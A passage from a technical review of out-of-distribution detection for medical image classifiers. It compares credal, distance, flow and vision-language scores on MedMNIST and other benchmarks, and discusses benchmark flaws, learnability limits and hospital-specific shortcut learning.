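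Löhr and colleagues' method, CreWare, also needs one network, but it builds the credal set from the training images closest to the new scan. Each training image gets a weight between 0 and 1, which is larger the closer its features are to the scan's. The total weight, e, measures the local evidence, and the credal set widens as e falls. If all the nearby training images are livers, the lowest plausible probability of liver is α^(1/e), where α is a setting fixed at 0.95. This lower limit is 0.995 when e = 10, 0.60 when e = 0.1, and 0.006 when e = 0.01, where the set contains almost every possible answer.

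Löhr and colleagues also trained their networks on BloodMNIST and used the entropy gap as the OOD score. The table compares CreWare's AUROCs with those of a credal set from ten networks and the single-network decalibration method.

| Unfamiliar dataset | Ten networks | Decalibration | CreWare |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 77.3% | 73.0% | 90.6% |
| TissueMNIST | 44.0% | 73.4% | 99.9% |
| DermaMNIST | 63.7% | 69.8% | 96.2% |
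| RetinaMNIST | 6.7% | 25.8% | 99.5% |
| OCTMNIST (cross-sections of the retina) | 18.0% | 44.5% | 99.8% |
| BreastMNIST (breast ultrasound) | 2.5% | 9.5% | 98.3% |

The ten networks disagreed more about familiar blood cell images than about unfamiliar breast ultrasounds. The last row of the entropy table shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. This failure would have been hard to predict from results on ordinary photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and the similar CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, the same method had an AUROC of 91.8%, close to CreWare's 93.1%.

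Löhr and colleagues found a similar contrast when they added simulated artefacts to the blood-cell images. As the artefacts became more severe and accuracy fell, CreWare's sets grew substantially, while the other methods' sets barely changed.

Results for ensembles also vary between papers. On PathMNIST, Tang and colleagues' five-network ensemble scored 44.0%, while the ten-network credal set scored 77.3%. The two groups used different training settings and uncertainty scores, so a method's name alone is a poor guide to its performance.

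Li, Lu and colleagues object that uncertainty about a label is not the same as unfamiliarity. Löhr and colleagues do not claim to have resolved this objection, but they point out that CreWare compares each scan directly with the training data. In that respect, it is as much a distance score as a credal one.

### Distance from the training scans

Each scan's features can be treated as a point in space, and a distance score is a measure of how far that point lies from the training points. ResNet-18 produces 512 final features per scan, so the space has 512 dimensions.

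Plain distance is misleading when some features naturally vary more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d_k = √[(x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)]

Here x is the scan's feature vector, μ_k is the average feature vector of class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The OOD score is the distance to the nearest class. Suppose a scan differs from the average liver by 2 in one feature and matches it in the rest. If that feature has a variance of 4 among the training scans, its standard deviation is 2 and the distance is 2/2 = 1, which is unremarkable. If the variance is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the same difference gives a distance of 4.

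The formula assumes that each class forms one oval cloud around its average. Suppose the training livers come from two scanners and form two clusters at −3 and +3 on some feature. Their average is 0 and their variance is about 9. A new scan at 0 has a distance of zero, so it looks familiar even though no training scan is near it. The training livers themselves have a distance of about 1.

A nearest-neighbour score avoids this mistake because it uses the distance to the k-th closest training scan, without computing an average. In the same example with k = 1, the scan at 0 has a score of 3 and a scan at +3 has a score of about zero. However, the detector must store and search the features of every training image, about 34,500 for OrganAMNIST. In the organ datasets with k = 10, all ten neighbours could be slices of the same patient's liver, so a scan could look familiar because it resembles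 a single patient.

The Residual score is meant to detect features that combine in ways they never did in the training scans. There are many features, but they tend to vary together, so most of the variation among training scans lies along a smaller number of directions. The score is the length of the part of a scan's feature vector that falls outside those directions. In two dimensions, suppose all the training scans lie along the horizontal axis between 0 and 5. A scan at (3, 2) has a residual of 2, while a scan at (300, 0) has a residual of 0 because it lies on the same axis, even though it is far from all the training scans.

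Virtual-logit Matching, or ViM, combines the residual with the logits. It multiplies the residual by a constant, so that it is on the same scale as the logits, and treats the result v as the logit of an extra class meaning "none of these":

ViM score = exp(v) / [exp(v) + Σ_k exp(z_k)]

With logits (4, 1, 0) and v = 2, the score is 0.11. A larger residual, with v = 6, raises it to 0.87. With logits (8, 5, 4), however, v = 6 gives a score of 0.11 again. A large residual therefore raises the score less when the logits are large, so ViM shares part of the energy score's weakness.

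Lotfi and colleagues use a normalizing flow, which can learn more complicated shapes than one oval per class. A flow is a chain of reversible steps that converts the training features into points from a standard normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve in many dimensions. A scan is unfamiliar if its features have a low probability density under the trained flow. The density follows from the change-of-variables rule:

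ln p(x) = ln p_Z(f(x)) + ln |det(∂f/∂x)|

Here f is the whole chain of steps and p_Z is the density of the normal distribution. The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The OOD score is −ln p(x).

If the model uses a single feature x, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 across the training scans, the flow can learn f(x) = (x − 5)/2. A scan with x = 5 maps to 0, where the log density of the bell curve is −0.92. The squeezing term is ln(1/2) = −0.69, and the OOD score is the negative of their sum, 1.61. A scan with x = 11 maps to 3 and has a score of 6.11.

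With many features, the difficulty is to find steps that are flexible, easy to reverse and cheap to correct for. Lotfi and colleagues follow a design called RealNVP, which uses coupling layers. Each layer splits the feature vector into two parts and leaves the first part, x₁, unchanged. It rescales and shifts the second part, x₂, by amounts that depend on the first:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

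Small neural networks compute s and t from the first part of the input, which the layer leaves unchanged. Suppose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the networks output s = ln 2 and t = −1. Then y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. To reverse the step, the layer recomputes s and t from y₁ and recovers x₂ = (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The correction term is the sum of the s values, here ln 2. Different layers leave different parts unchanged, so every feature can change over several layers.

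The detector is a flow with four coupling layers. To make its input, Lotfi and colleagues averaged the output of each of the ResNet-18's five stages over the image, joined the results into one vector and scaled it to length 1. In a standard ResNet-18, this vector has 1,024 numbers. They used the MedMNIST team's pretrained organ classifier and left its weights unchanged, so a hospital could add such a detector to an approved model without altering the model's predictions. On their organ benchmark, the flow's score had the highest AUROC of the 11 they compared.

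Lotfi and colleagues trained the flow without any OOD images, but they used breast ultrasound images from BreastMNIST to choose the final version, keeping the one that best separated them from OrganAMNIST validation images. BreastMNIST was not one of the test datasets, so this is not direct leakage, but the detector still depended on having OOD examples. The reported number of training images, 41,072, also equals the size of the original OrganAMNIST training and validation sets combined. If that count is right, the flow had already trained on the OrganAMNIST images used to select the final version.

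Probability density can be misleading in high dimensions. In a standard normal distribution with 1,024 dimensions, nearly all points lie about 32 units from the centre, yet the density is highest at the centre. A scan that the flow maps to the centre could therefore get a very low OOD score, even though training scans almost never land there. Lotfi and colleagues also note that flows trained directly on pixels often learn simple image statistics instead of meaningful content, so they trained theirs on features.

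### Why the choice of layer matters

A network's early stages respond mostly to texture and edges, while its later stages respond more to the shapes and patterns that separate the classes. A grainy image from a new scanner may therefore stand out only in the early features, and an unknown disease only in the late ones.

Lotfi and colleagues tested this by varying how many stages fed their flow. Using all five worked best overall, both on the organ data and on a second benchmark of brain MRI scans. However, the last two stages alone did better on brain scans with unfamiliar diagnoses, such as stroke, and on those from unfamiliar patient groups, such as children. This may be because the early features added variation unrelated to these changes. The best choice of stages therefore depends on which changes a developer most needs to detect.

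Late features mainly preserve what separates the known classes, and Ray's experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that separating the classes further can hurt OOD detection. Adding CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls the features of each class closer together, improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray's explanation is that the penalty also distorts the covariance used in the Mahalanobis distance. The difference is small, and all the networks outside the ensemble used one fixed random seed, so some of it could be due to chance.

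Ray's detector joins features from an early and a late stage, 640 numbers in all. It beat both a deep ensemble (88.3%) and a nearest-neighbour score (89.7%), but the comparison favours it because its final step learned from 5,000 pictures of house numbers, and one of the three test sets consisted of other pictures from the same dataset. The baseline methods had no such examples.

### Comparing a scan with text

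Vision-language models offer a different kind of reference point. They consist of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on images with captions so that a matching image and text get similar feature vectors. To classify a scan, the user writes a short description of each class, such as "a CT image showing the liver", and the model picks the description closest to the image. The measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

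s = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Here v is the image vector and t is the text vector. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The simplest OOD score is the negative of the highest similarity. A popular alternative, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), divides the similarities by a temperature τ, applies softmax and takes the negative of the top probability. Similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 give a top probability of only 0.37 if τ = 1, because the numbers are close together. With τ = 0.05, it is 0.87. But MCM, like ordinary softmax, depends only on the differences between the similarities. Similarities of 0.10, 0.00 and −0.10 also give 0.87, although the image matches every description much less well.

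*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested these scores on eye photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lung tissue. The semantic-shift images showed diseases missing from the list of descriptions, such as glaucoma for the eye model and COVID-19 for the X-ray model. The covariate-shift images kept the same labels but were very wide-angle eye photographs, chest CT in place of X-ray, and colon tissue in place of lung. Under Hong and colleagues' scheme, the last two would be contextual shifts, because the modality or the organ has changed. The far-OOD images were 300 photographs from ImageNet.

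They also compared simple descriptions with more detailed ones written by ChatGPT-4o, which mention signs of disease, the imaging technique and the anatomy. The table shows the AUROC of MCM for one model in each field, without further training.

| Model and images | Descriptions | Semantic shift | Covariate shift | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR, eye photographs | Simple | 53.9% | 42.4% | 76.4% |
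| FLAIR, eye photographs | Detailed | 66.7% | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| UniMedCLIP, chest X-rays | Simple | 53.7% | 75.9% | 62.9% |
| UniMedCLIP, chest X-rays | Detailed | 71.1% | 82.5% | 35.1% |
| QuiltNet, lung tissue | Simple | 55.9% | 39.8% | 51.9% |
| QuiltNet, lung tissue | Detailed | 63.0% | 37.5% | 59.3% |

With simple descriptions, all three models were barely better than guessing on unknown diseases. Detailed descriptions helped with these diseases and more than doubled the eye model's AUROC on wide-angle photographs, but they made the X-ray model much worse at recognising ordinary photographs as unfamiliar. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models assign nearly all such photographs to a single class with high confidence. In contrast, CLIP, a general model with little medical training, separated ImageNet photographs from medical images almost perfectly but failed to classify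 the medical images.

Ju and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 50 familiar images per class, using a method called LoCoOp together with the detailed descriptions. This raised the AUROC on unknown diseases in all three fields, to between 69.5% and 77.9%. But the eye model's AUROC on wide-angle photographs fell from 87.7% to 62.4%.

The medical imaging conference MICCAI accepted Ju and colleagues' study and published its reviews. One meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but wrote that the study "somewhat overstates its claims", and advised comparing its method with established OOD detectors that do not use text. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether matching a scan to descriptions works better than measuring its distance from the training scans.

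## When the unfamiliar dataset contains the same organs

Lotfi and colleagues used OrganAMNIST as the familiar dataset in their organ benchmark and eight other MedMNIST datasets as OOD. Two of the eight, OrganCMNIST and OrganSMNIST, show the same organs in the same patients. They compared the normalizing flow with ten existing scores, including softmax, Mahalanobis, ReAct and ViM.

The flow had an overall AUROC of 93.80%, compared with 88.08% for ViM and 87.05% for ReAct, but its results varied widely between datasets. FPR95 in this table is the share of familiar axial crops that the detector flags as OOD when it catches 95% of the OOD images.

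| OOD dataset | Content | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrganCMNIST | Same organs, coronal view | 78.19% | 61.43% |
| OrganSMNIST | Same organs, sagittal view | 85.79% | 44.24% |
| ChestMNIST | Chest X-rays | 98.97% | 4.09% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays of children | 97.87% | 6.54% |
| PathMNIST, DermaMNIST, RetinaMNIST, BloodMNIST | Colour images | 100% each | 0% each |

To catch 95% of the coronal crops, the detector has to flag about 10,900 of the 17,778 axial test crops, compared with about 730 to catch the same share of ChestMNIST images.

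The flow does worst on the two organ views, which are the only subtle shifts in the benchmark. Lotfi and colleagues cite the two X-ray results as evidence that the flow can detect subtle shifts, but a whole chest X-ray is obviously different from a CT crop of a spleen.

The overall AUROC also depends on how many images each dataset contributes. A plain average of the eight AUROCs is 95.1%. Weighting each dataset by its number of test images gives the reported 93.8%, so Lotfi and colleagues probably pooled all the OOD images. In that pool, ChestMNIST supplies 42% of the images and the two organ views supply 32%. The detector's AUROC would be 82.1% on the organ views alone and 99.3% on everything else.

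The flow also needed long training to outperform ViM. Its AUROC was 88.44% after 10 passes through the training data, about the same as ViM's, and reached 93.8% only after 100. Halving the training data had a much smaller effect, lowering the AUROC to 92.66%.

### How far overlap limits the score

The low AUROC on coronal crops could mean that the flow is a weak detector, or that some coronal crops look like axial ones. A femoral head, for example, is roughly round from every direction, and a 28 × 28 crop contains little else to distinguish the two views.

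Suppose a share p of the OOD images is indistinguishable from the familiar images, in the sense that both follow exactly the same distribution. Suppose also that the detector separates the rest perfectly. A random OOD image is separable with probability 1 − p, and it then scores higher than a random familiar image every time. With probability p it is a look-alike, which is as likely to score lower as higher. Ties count as half, as in the definition used by Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. The best possible result is therefore:

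AUROC = (1 − p) × 1 + p × ½ = 1 − p/2

A similar limit applies to the catch rate. A detector with a false alarm rate of f also flags a share f of the look-alikes, because it cannot tell them from familiar images:

Catch rate = (1 − p) + p × f

If p = 0.4, the best AUROC is 80%, and the best catch rate at a 5% false alarm rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 62%. If p is above 0.05, the best FPR95 is 1 − 0.05/p, found by setting the catch rate to 95% and solving for the false alarm rate f.

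| Share of look-alikes, p | Best AUROC | Best catch rate at 5% false alarms | Best FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 81% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 62% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 95% |

These formulas put an upper limit on the share of coronal crops that are look-alikes. The AUROC of 78.19% alone allows a share of up to 44%, but the FPR95 gives a much tighter limit. At the FPR95 threshold, the flow left 38.57% of the axial crops unflagged, so it must have left about the same share of the look-alikes unflagged. It left only 5% of all coronal crops unflagged, so look-alikes can make up at most 0.05/0.3857, or 13%, of the coronal crops. The same calculation gives a limit of 9% for the sagittal crops.

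With 13% look-alikes, the best possible AUROC would still be 93.5%, so exact overlap explains less than a third of the flow's shortfall on coronal crops. The rest must come from crops that partly resemble axial ones, or from differences that the flow does not use. Training an ordinary classifier to tell the two views apart could show which. An AUROC of 99%, for example, would mean that the differences exist and the flow does not use them.

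Such a classifier would have an advantage because it would learn from coronal examples. An OOD detector normally learns only from familiar images, and Fang and colleagues study the limits this imposes. They call OOD detection learnable for a set of familiar and unfamiliar distribution pairs if a single training method approaches the best achievable performance on every pair as the number of familiar training images grows. They proved in a 2022 conference paper that, outside trivial cases, no method can do this if the two distributions overlap in any of the pairs. That proof applied to a detector's error rate, and they extended the result to AUROC in the 2024 version.

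For example, a training set might be half type A images and half type B. The unfamiliar images might all look like type A at one hospital and all look like type B at another. A detector that gives type A the higher OOD score would have an AUROC of 75% at the first hospital and 25% at the second, and a detector that gives type B the higher score would have the reverse. The training images are the same in both cases, so more of them would not help a developer choose between the two detectors.

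Fang and colleagues define OOD images as images from classes absent in training, so a coronal liver would not count. Right kidneys would fit this definition better if a sagittal model had been trained on left kidneys but not right ones. They would then be a new class, although their crops look almost the same as left-kidney crops.

Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are far too many possible images for the guarantee to be useful in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches a similar negative result under a weaker definition of learnability. It also shows that detection is learnable in some cases, such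 as when the familiar images form a convex region that contains no unfamiliar ones.

Detection may still work well for a particular pair of datasets. Fang and colleagues conclude that it is learnable when the unfamiliar images clearly differ in both class and style, as the colour datasets in Lotfi and colleagues' benchmark do. Fang and colleagues also advise against expecting any single detector to work everywhere.

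### Whether to flag a coronal liver

It is not obvious that a better detector should score higher on OrganCMNIST. Liver is one of the axial classifier's classes, so the classifier may label a coronal liver correctly, and flagging the image would then waste a radiologist's time. Gutbrod and colleagues put shifted images of known classes in a separate category, "cs-ID" (covariate-shifted in-distribution).

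The case for flagging coronal images is that the axial classifier was not trained on them, so any correct labels would be lucky results of organs looking similar in the two views. A coronal slice may also mean that someone sent the wrong series to the software, which staff would want to know even if the label were correct.

The classifier's accuracy on the new view matters most. In *Improving Calibration and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, Karimi and Gholipour (2020) compared a detector's flags with the model's performance on the same organ under different imaging settings. Their networks outline organs in 3D scans. The detector computes the singular values of the network's last set of 14 feature maps, which measure the strength of the maps' main patterns. It then takes the logarithms of these values and scales the resulting 14-number vector to length 1. A scan's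 OOD score is the distance from its vector to the closest vector from a training scan.

Karimi and Gholipour used three sets of 20 liver MRI scans, named SPIR, DUAL-In and DUAL-Out after the scanner settings. A network trained on the two DUAL sets failed on SPIR, with a Dice score of about 0.40 (Dice measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, and 1 is perfect). The detector perfectly separated the SPIR scans from the familiar ones. A network trained on SPIR and DUAL-In worked well on DUAL-Out, with a Dice score of 0.886, and the detector did not flag most of the DUAL-Out scans. A clinic would want a detector to flag unfamiliar scans only when the network fails on them, as this one mostly did, but the test was small. Karimi and Gholipour note that it would have been hard to predict from looking at the scans which networks would fail.

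Lotfi and colleagues measured how well the flow separates the views, but not how often the axial classifier is right about coronal crops. An AUROC of 78.19% makes the flow a poor safety check if the classifier is usually wrong about these crops, but many of the flow's supposed misses are good decisions if the classifier is usually right. A hospital hardly needs an OOD detector for this shift anyway, because CT files normally record the slice direction and simple software can check it.

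### How photograph benchmarks handle shared classes

Researchers working with ordinary photographs have met the same problem, mostly by accident. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined the datasets commonly used as OOD for classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. They count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any of those classes, even in the background. They checked 400 random images from each dataset by hand and found that 59.5% of those from Places (photographs of scenes), 57.0% from Species (plants, animals and fungi) and 25.6% from Textures broke this rule.

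Some of this contamination, which Bitterwolf and colleagues call categorical contamination, is visible from the class names. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1k has a class "hay". Incidental contamination shows up only in individual images, such as a picture of the sky with a plane in it.

Contamination, where an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set includes images of known classes, can make a better model look worse. One photograph shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet-1k class. A strong model recognised the pole with high confidence, which the benchmark counts as a failure to detect an OOD image, while a weaker model recognised nothing, had low confidence and was credited with a detection. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed errors were images that contained a known class.

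By this rule, every image in OrganCMNIST is categorically contaminated. An ideal detector would treat the coronal crops as familiar, so its AUROC would be 50%. The flow's 78.19% would then be too high rather than too low. The heart and lungs in the chest X-rays would also count as contamination.

However, a detector can still tell apart images that share a class. If the 59.5% of Places images that are contaminated were indistinguishable from the in-distribution images, no detector could have an AUROC above about 70%. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 94.6% on the full dataset for the best of 21 detectors. That detector is probably picking up differences in style or composition between the two collections, and many of its apparent successes would count as mistakes under Bitterwolf and colleagues' rule.

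The usual remedy is to check every image. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this to build NINCO, a dataset of 5,879 images in 64 classes, with no known class visible in any image. But these images come from other collections, so a detector can rely on differences between sources.

Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided that by looking for OOD images inside ImageNet-1k itself. An earlier project had relabelled the dataset's 50,000 validation images and failed to assign 2,597 to any class. Human annotators re-examined those images, using reverse image search and descriptions from an AI model. They confirmed 655 as OOD, found a known class in 962, and could not decide about the other 980, more than a third of the images they re-examined.

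The 655 images were much harder to detect than the NINCO images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best detector for one strong model accepted 65.0% of the 655 images as familiar, compared with 16.9% of the NINCO images. This is partly because the 655 images were selected from those that people had already mistaken for a known class.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models that compare an image with the names of both known and unknown classes. When a language model supplied the names of unknown classes that might appear, the vision-language models accepted 58.6% of the OOD images on average. With the true names, the average fell to 13.8%. The models could therefore distinguish the classes fairly well when given the right names, but developers would not normally know which names to list. This resembles the difficulty in Fang and colleagues'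 theorems, where the training data contain no information about what will appear later.

### Tests with an organ missing from training

For CT scans, the closest equivalent is to remove an organ from the training data and use it as the OOD class. The new images come from the same patients and scanners as the familiar ones, so only the organ changes. Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues did this with all three organ datasets in *Know Your Space* (2022).

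Their method trains a classifier so that its energy score separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Real OOD images are hard to collect, so they made synthetic ones by damaging training images. One technique distorts an image, cuts it into 16 patches and shuffles them. Another passes the image through a large random filter. They also made synthetic familiar examples, as feature vectors rather than images. For each organ, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the features, drew 10,000 random points from it and kept one from the sparse outer edge.

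Training then adds two penalties to the usual loss, one for synthetic familiar examples with energy above −20 and one for damaged images with energy below −7. Each penalty is the square of the distance from the threshold, so a damaged image with an energy of −10 has a penalty of 3² = 9. The penalties are meant to make the classifier accept unusual examples of known organs and reject images that no longer show an organ.

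The table gives the AUROC on the missing organs. VOS creates its synthetic outliers as feature vectors, NDA creates them as images, and G-ODIN uses none. NDA++ also trains on altered images as extra familiar examples.

| Method | OrganAMNIST | OrganCMNIST | OrganSMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 98.1% | 97.5% | 93.9% |
| VOS | 62.2% | 58.8% | 47.0% |
| G-ODIN | 89.9% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| NDA | 44.4% | 83.8% | 83.9% |
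| NDA++ | 75.6% | 81.5% | 88.1% |

The new method outperforms the best alternative on each dataset by about 6 to 14 percentage points. Its lead over VOS is large, but VOS is a weak baseline here.

These results also depend on which organs were missing. The appendix lists classes 2, 3 and 4 as new and classes 1 and 5 to 11 as known. There are 11 classes, so the numbering must start at 1. MedMNIST's labels begin with bladder, left femur, right femur and heart, so the missing organs were the two femoral heads and the heart.

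Holding out the femoral heads probably made for a fairly easy test. They are the only bones among the 11 classes, so they look unlike the other organs, and removing both left no near-identical class in training. Removing one kidney and keeping the other would be a much harder test, especially in the sagittal view.

The way Narayanaswamy and colleagues divided their data may also have raised the AUROC. They used 90% of the images of known organs for training and 10% for testing, and they do not mention keeping each patient's images together. If they divided the images at random, many test images of known organs would have had a neighbouring slice of the same organ in the training set, which would have made them look unusually familiar.

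Narayanaswamy and colleagues also tested whole datasets as OOD. Their method's average AUROCs were 99.7% for OrganAMNIST, 99.1% for OrganCMNIST and 98.2% for OrganSMNIST. They describe testing each MedMNIST dataset against "the remaining 7 datasets", which would include the other organ views, but the detailed results in the appendix list only five: BloodMNIST, PathMNIST, DermaMNIST, OCTMNIST and TissueMNIST. The averages over those five match the reported figures, so they exclude the other organ views.

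Narayanaswamy and colleagues' detector is therefore not necessarily better than Lotfi and colleagues', even though it scored 99.7% against 93.80%. Without the organ views, the flow's AUROC is 99.3%, although the remaining datasets still differ between the two benchmarks.

Karimi and Gholipour also tested their detector on unseen organs. They trained a network on eight datasets covering the fetal brain, prostate, heart and liver, then gave it scans from datasets of the pancreas, spleen and hippocampus, a small structure in the brain. Their detector had an AUROC of 1.00, while an uncertainty score based on dropout had 0.62. The uncertainty score caught 48% of the OOD scans and wrongly flagged 37% of the familiar ones.

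The perfect score is good evidence that the detector can recognise a new collection of scans, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a new organ. The pancreas and spleen scans came from different collections than the liver CT scans used in training, so scanners and patients changed along with the organ. An abdominal CT scan also usually shows the liver, spleen and pancreas together, so the training scans probably included many spleens, and the "unseen" spleen scans probably contained livers.

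### Why perfect scores on very different images say little

The flow scored 100% on the four colour datasets, but simple rules can do as well on such pairs. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical software company VUNO, tested this by separating fundus photographs (ordinary photographs of the back of the eye) from other images, including chest X-rays, brain MRI, skin photographs and other types of eye scan.

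The study compared a fine-tuned ResNet-18 with a much simpler method, which computes 39 hand-designed measurements of each image, such as brightness, colour and shape, and passes them to a collection of decision trees. Both had an AUROC of 1.000 at every image size. At the smallest size, the simple method classified 99.9% of the external test images correctly and the neural network 99.7%. The simple method took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 183 for the network.

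The three most influential measurements were how round the visible area is, whether all four corners are dark, and how smooth the texture is. None of them requires knowledge of eye disease. A detector that relied on them would score perfectly on this test, but it would also accept any round, dark-cornered fundus photograph, including one showing a disease missing from training.

Both methods were trained with examples of non-fundus images, which makes the task easier than ordinary OOD detection. The study describes its external test data as unseen, but two of the sources, a set of skin photographs and a set of endoscopy images, are also listed as training sources. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how the methods would handle new kinds of image, but they still show that a few crude cues can produce a perfect score.

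Far-OOD tests are still worth running, because some detectors fail them. With OrganAMNIST as the familiar dataset, Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that NDA had an AUROC of only 32.4% on blood cells, even though those images are in colour. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many detectors also struggled with supposedly easy artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken camera, particularly some detectors that did well on natural photographs.

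## When the scan comes from another hospital or scanner

An organ classifier will seldom receive a picture of blood cells, but it will certainly receive scans from new scanners, because hospitals replace their equipment and developers sell the same software to many hospitals. Cross-site shift, meaning the differences between hospitals, usually involves several changes at once, and an OOD detector that examines one scan at a time can detect only some of them.

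| What differs | Example | Visible in a single scan? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Manufacturer, detector, reconstruction software | Often |
| Protocol | Slice thickness, exposure time, X-ray tube current | Often |
| Contrast | Whether the patient received an injected dye, and how long before the scan | Usually |
| Image handling | Compression, markers in the corner, inverted greys | Often |
| Patients | Age, body size, severity of illness | Sometimes |
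| Disease mix | Pneumonia in 1% of X-rays or in 34% | No |
| Labelling | Whether "possible pneumonia" counts as pneumonia | No |

The protocol alone can change an image noticeably. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-OOD*, explain that thicker CT slices are less noisy but blur fine structures, and that a longer exposure or stronger tube current also reduces noise. These settings can also change within one hospital when it updates a protocol or buys a new machine.

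### How a network learns the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. MedMNIST repackages the NIH collection as ChestMNIST.

Zech and colleagues trained one network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the hospital could be identified without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

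A network trained to find pneumonia in X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH can reduce its training error by raising the probability of pneumonia for every image that looks like Mount Sinai's, whatever the lungs show. This works because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of NIH's. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients, many of them too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software for Mount Sinai also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

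Zech and colleagues measured how far this shortcut goes by ranking X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. This ranking separated X-rays with pneumonia from those without at an AUROC of 86.1%. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH reached 93.1% on the two hospitals' combined test images, but only 80.5% on Mount Sinai's alone and 73.3% on NIH's. It reached 81.5% on Indiana's images, so it did not really get worse at reading X-rays there. Comparisons between sick Mount Sinai patients and healthy NIH patients had inflated the 93.1%, and these comparisons are of no use to a doctor who works in one hospital.

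A second experiment gives better evidence that the shortcut does harm. Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the network's AUROC was 73.9% on the training hospitals and 73.2% in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 89.9% on the training hospitals and fell to 64.1% in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but AUROC there dropped significantly with all four unequal divisions.

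Training at a single hospital does not necessarily remove the problem. A network correctly classified all 6,254 test X-rays from Mount Sinai as inpatient or emergency-department images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the greys inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced many more examples. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Networks trained on a dataset from a single region also did much worse elsewhere, although the researchers had expected such a dataset to be safer. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that cropping the images to the lungs did not stop networks from learning to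 identify the images' source. One suggested reason is that a hospital might use a particular machine only on its COVID-19 ward, so recognising the machine reveals the diagnosis.

An OOD score built on such a network uses these features. In Zech and colleagues' data, the hospital system accounted for more of the variation between images than pneumonia did. A distance score should therefore detect a new hospital more easily than a new disease.

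### What the best detector in OpenMIBOOD detects

The OpenMIBOOD benchmark shows this pattern clearly. Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 scores on 14 datasets, using classifiers for three tasks:

- In MIDOG, the classifier sorts small crops of tumour tissue into dividing cells, cells that resemble them, and neither.
- In PhaKIR, it names the instrument in a video frame of a gallbladder operation, or reports that there is none.
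- In OASIS-3, it separates brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of people with normal cognition.

The table gives the AUROC of five of the scores on near-OOD images. The last column, which is not included in the average, gives their AUROC on near-OOD photographs with an ImageNet classifier.

| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
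| Mahalanobis ensemble | 91.84% | 97.11% | 99.46% | 96.14% | 54.48% |
| ViM | 62.67% | 81.14% | 98.40% | 80.74% | 72.08% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 63.21% | 76.48% | 96.15% | 78.61% | 55.44% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.63% | 55.44% | 97.66% | 71.58% | 71.10% |
| Softmax probability | 55.90% | 50.16% | 53.50% | 53.19% | 76.02% |

Of the five scores, softmax probability is the best on photographs and the worst on medical images, where it is barely better than guessing. A developer who chose a score based on photograph benchmarks would probably choose badly. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which makes their features more compact and the distances between them more informative, but the exact cause is still unknown.

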